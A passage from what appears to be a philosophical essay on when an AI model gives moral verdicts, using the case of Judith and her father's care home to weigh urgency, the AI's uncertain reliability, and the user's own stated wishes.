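An AI should shorten that wait when the decision is urgent. It should not respond to Sliwa's man at the lake by asking what he means by "expensive". If the care home needs an answer within the hour, the AI should give Judith the verdict first and the reasons afterwards, so that she can think about them once her father is safe. A pessimist who accepts deference in emergencies has no grounds to object to this.

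High stakes favour an early verdict if the AI is known to judge better than the person asking, because getting the answer right prevents more harm. If its reliability is unknown, as it is for current systems on questions like Judith's, high stakes also make a confident wrong verdict more dangerous. The AI should then say how unsure it is and suggest that she talk to Ruth or to someone who has examined her father. When little is at stake, withholding a verdict does little harm and gives the person a good chance to practise moral judgement.

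Judith's own wishes should usually settle the rest. She might have told the AI in January that she wanted to make up her own mind about her father and that it should only ask her questions. If she is worn out in May and asks for a verdict, the AI would not have to guess what she wants on reflection. It could remind her of what she said and ask whether she still means it. If she says she has thought about it for weeks and wants an answer, the AI should give her one.
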